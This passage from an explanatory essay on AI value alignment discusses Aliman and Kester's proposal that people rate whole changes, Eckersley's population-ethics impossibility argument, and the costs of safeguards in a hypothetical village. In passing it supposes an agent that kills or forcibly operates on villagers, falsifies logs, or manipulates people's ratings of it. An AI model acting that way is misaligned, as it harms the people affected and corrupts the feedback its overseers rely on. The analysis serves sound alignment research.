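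*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) calls the underlying mistake the "perspectival fallacy". The designers score future people's well-being as if they themselves were detached observers, so the score leaves out their own feelings about the outcome. They express those feelings when they call the outcome perverse. Aliman and Kester propose asking people now to rate the whole change. They write this rating as U_x(s, a, s′), the value that person x gives to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. Standard utilitarianism uses only U(s′).

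To combine the ratings, a society first agrees on a list of measurable factors and on a way to check the results, such as satisfaction with the AI system over time. Each person then divides a total weight of 1 among the factors and chooses how each should count, for example with diminishing returns. The society's function is the sum:

U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here wᵢⁿ is the weight that person n gives to the group of factors Cᵢ, and fᵢⁿ is the way she wants that group to count. Laws can set further limits on what the agent does. People would repeat the process regularly, just as they hold elections, and might use virtual reality to better understand the futures they were rating.

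The villagers would surely rate their own murder very low. Most would probably rate a false log and a compulsory brain operation low too, so the method blocks the same four routes as Russell's. It also works for the secret genocide, because the intended victims do the rating. But it depends on the villagers' attitudes towards each other. If the 95 healthy villagers each give 1 point to operating on their five miserable neighbours, and the five each give it −10, the total is 95 − 50 = 45 and the operation goes ahead. Legal rights might prevent this, but then the five would owe their protection to those rights rather than to the ratings.

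Babies and animals can't take part. The agent could also influence people's ratings between votes, or directly raise their satisfaction with it. Aliman and Kester had not tested the method when they published it, and left the first experiments for future work.

### Whether any single welfare function could be right

Peter Eckersley argued more generally that powerful machines shouldn't have a utility function. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018, revised 2019) relies on results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

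The best-known problem in population ethics is Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 each, and a second has 10,000 billion people with lives barely worth living, worth 1 each. Total welfare is 1,000 billion in the first world and 10,000 billion in the second, so the second ranks as better. Philosophers can avoid this by choosing a different formula, but Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any exact ranking of populations by welfare must lead to at least one of six conclusions that most people find unacceptable. These include the repugnant conclusion and the conclusion that it can be better to add people with terrible lives than to add a larger number with good ones. Minimising suffering avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that a world where nobody suffers does not get better when everyone in it becomes happier.

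The theorem matters for machines because an objective function is an exact ranking. A machine will act on whichever unacceptable conclusion its function implies, even in a strange case where a person with inconsistent intuitions can hesitate. Learning the function from people doesn't avoid this, because the theorem applies to any such ranking, wherever it comes from.

Eckersley therefore suggests making the objective itself uncertain. The machine could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or give probabilities to several rankings. The problem remains, because every ranking leads to at least one of the six conclusions. If the machine picked a ranking at random, at least one of those conclusions would have a probability of one in six or more. With n conclusions, the bound is 1/n. But an uncertain objective lets the machine recognise a doubtful case and ask for help. Eckersley ends with two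 conjectures, offered without proof, about how uncertain objectives relate to severe unintended consequences.

Leaving some outcomes unranked could help in the village. Suppose the agent prefers an action to doing nothing only if every theory it takes seriously agrees. The theories of welfare discussed so far all rank the cure at least as high as doing nothing, and nearly all rank it higher, so the agent can cure people. It won't kill them, because an ordinary utilitarian values an empty village at 0 and the suffering village at 80,000. It won't remove all their unpleasant feelings, because the ordinary utilitarian is indifferent and Martha Nussbaum would object. But the result depends on which theories the designer includes, and a single eccentric theory could block the cure.

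Aliman and Kester agree with Eckersley that using such rankings without further precautions is a safety risk, but they argue that the theorems don't apply to ratings of whole changes. People in a huge, poor population might reasonably oppose a policy that led to a small, rich one, because getting there could involve mass death. This explains why the starting point matters, but it doesn't fully avoid the theorems. If these people rate several possible futures from the same starting point, and the futures differ only in who will be born, their combined ratings still rank those futures exactly.

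Other philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion and say that a good theory needn't avoid it. This makes the theorem much less of a problem, though many people will find the conclusion too hard to accept. There is also a practical reply. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* quotes the philosopher John Broome, who regards the uncertainty as especially intractable but says that people have to act on climate change anyway. A machine that waits for agreement can also do harm. In the untreated village, each year of waiting adds 950 units of suffering that the cure would have prevented.

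Eckersley's argument shows that no exact function can match all of people's intuitions about populations, but not that every exact function would be disastrous. Most of the disasters in the village happened simply because the objective left out something the villagers already had.

### What the protection costs

The repairs that work best in the village track what happens to each person who was there at the start, and most of them give weight to what that person wants before the agent changes her. A total taken at the end can't include this, because it has no record of who died or lost something along the way. Under the best repairs, the agent also forgoes some reductions in suffering that it could have achieved. The table compares each repair with the cure, which leaves 2,000 units.

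| Addition | Extra suffering it can leave in the village |
|---|---|
| Asking permission | 400 units for each person who refuses treatment |
| Counting relief only for people who remain intact | 1,200 units if all five incurable villagers want an operation to end their bodily pain |
| Penalising lost options | none if the penalty is moderate, 38,000 units if it is too high |
| Quantilisation | 10,000 units if the best ordinary plans leave 12,000 |
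| Learning what people want | 950 units for each year spent asking before the cure begins |
| Letting the villagers rate each change | 400 units for each person whose treatment the others vote down |

The agent could avoid the 1,200 units by letting the five choose surgery for themselves. But if one of them were a baby, someone else would have to decide whether to leave the baby in pain or permanently change what it could feel.
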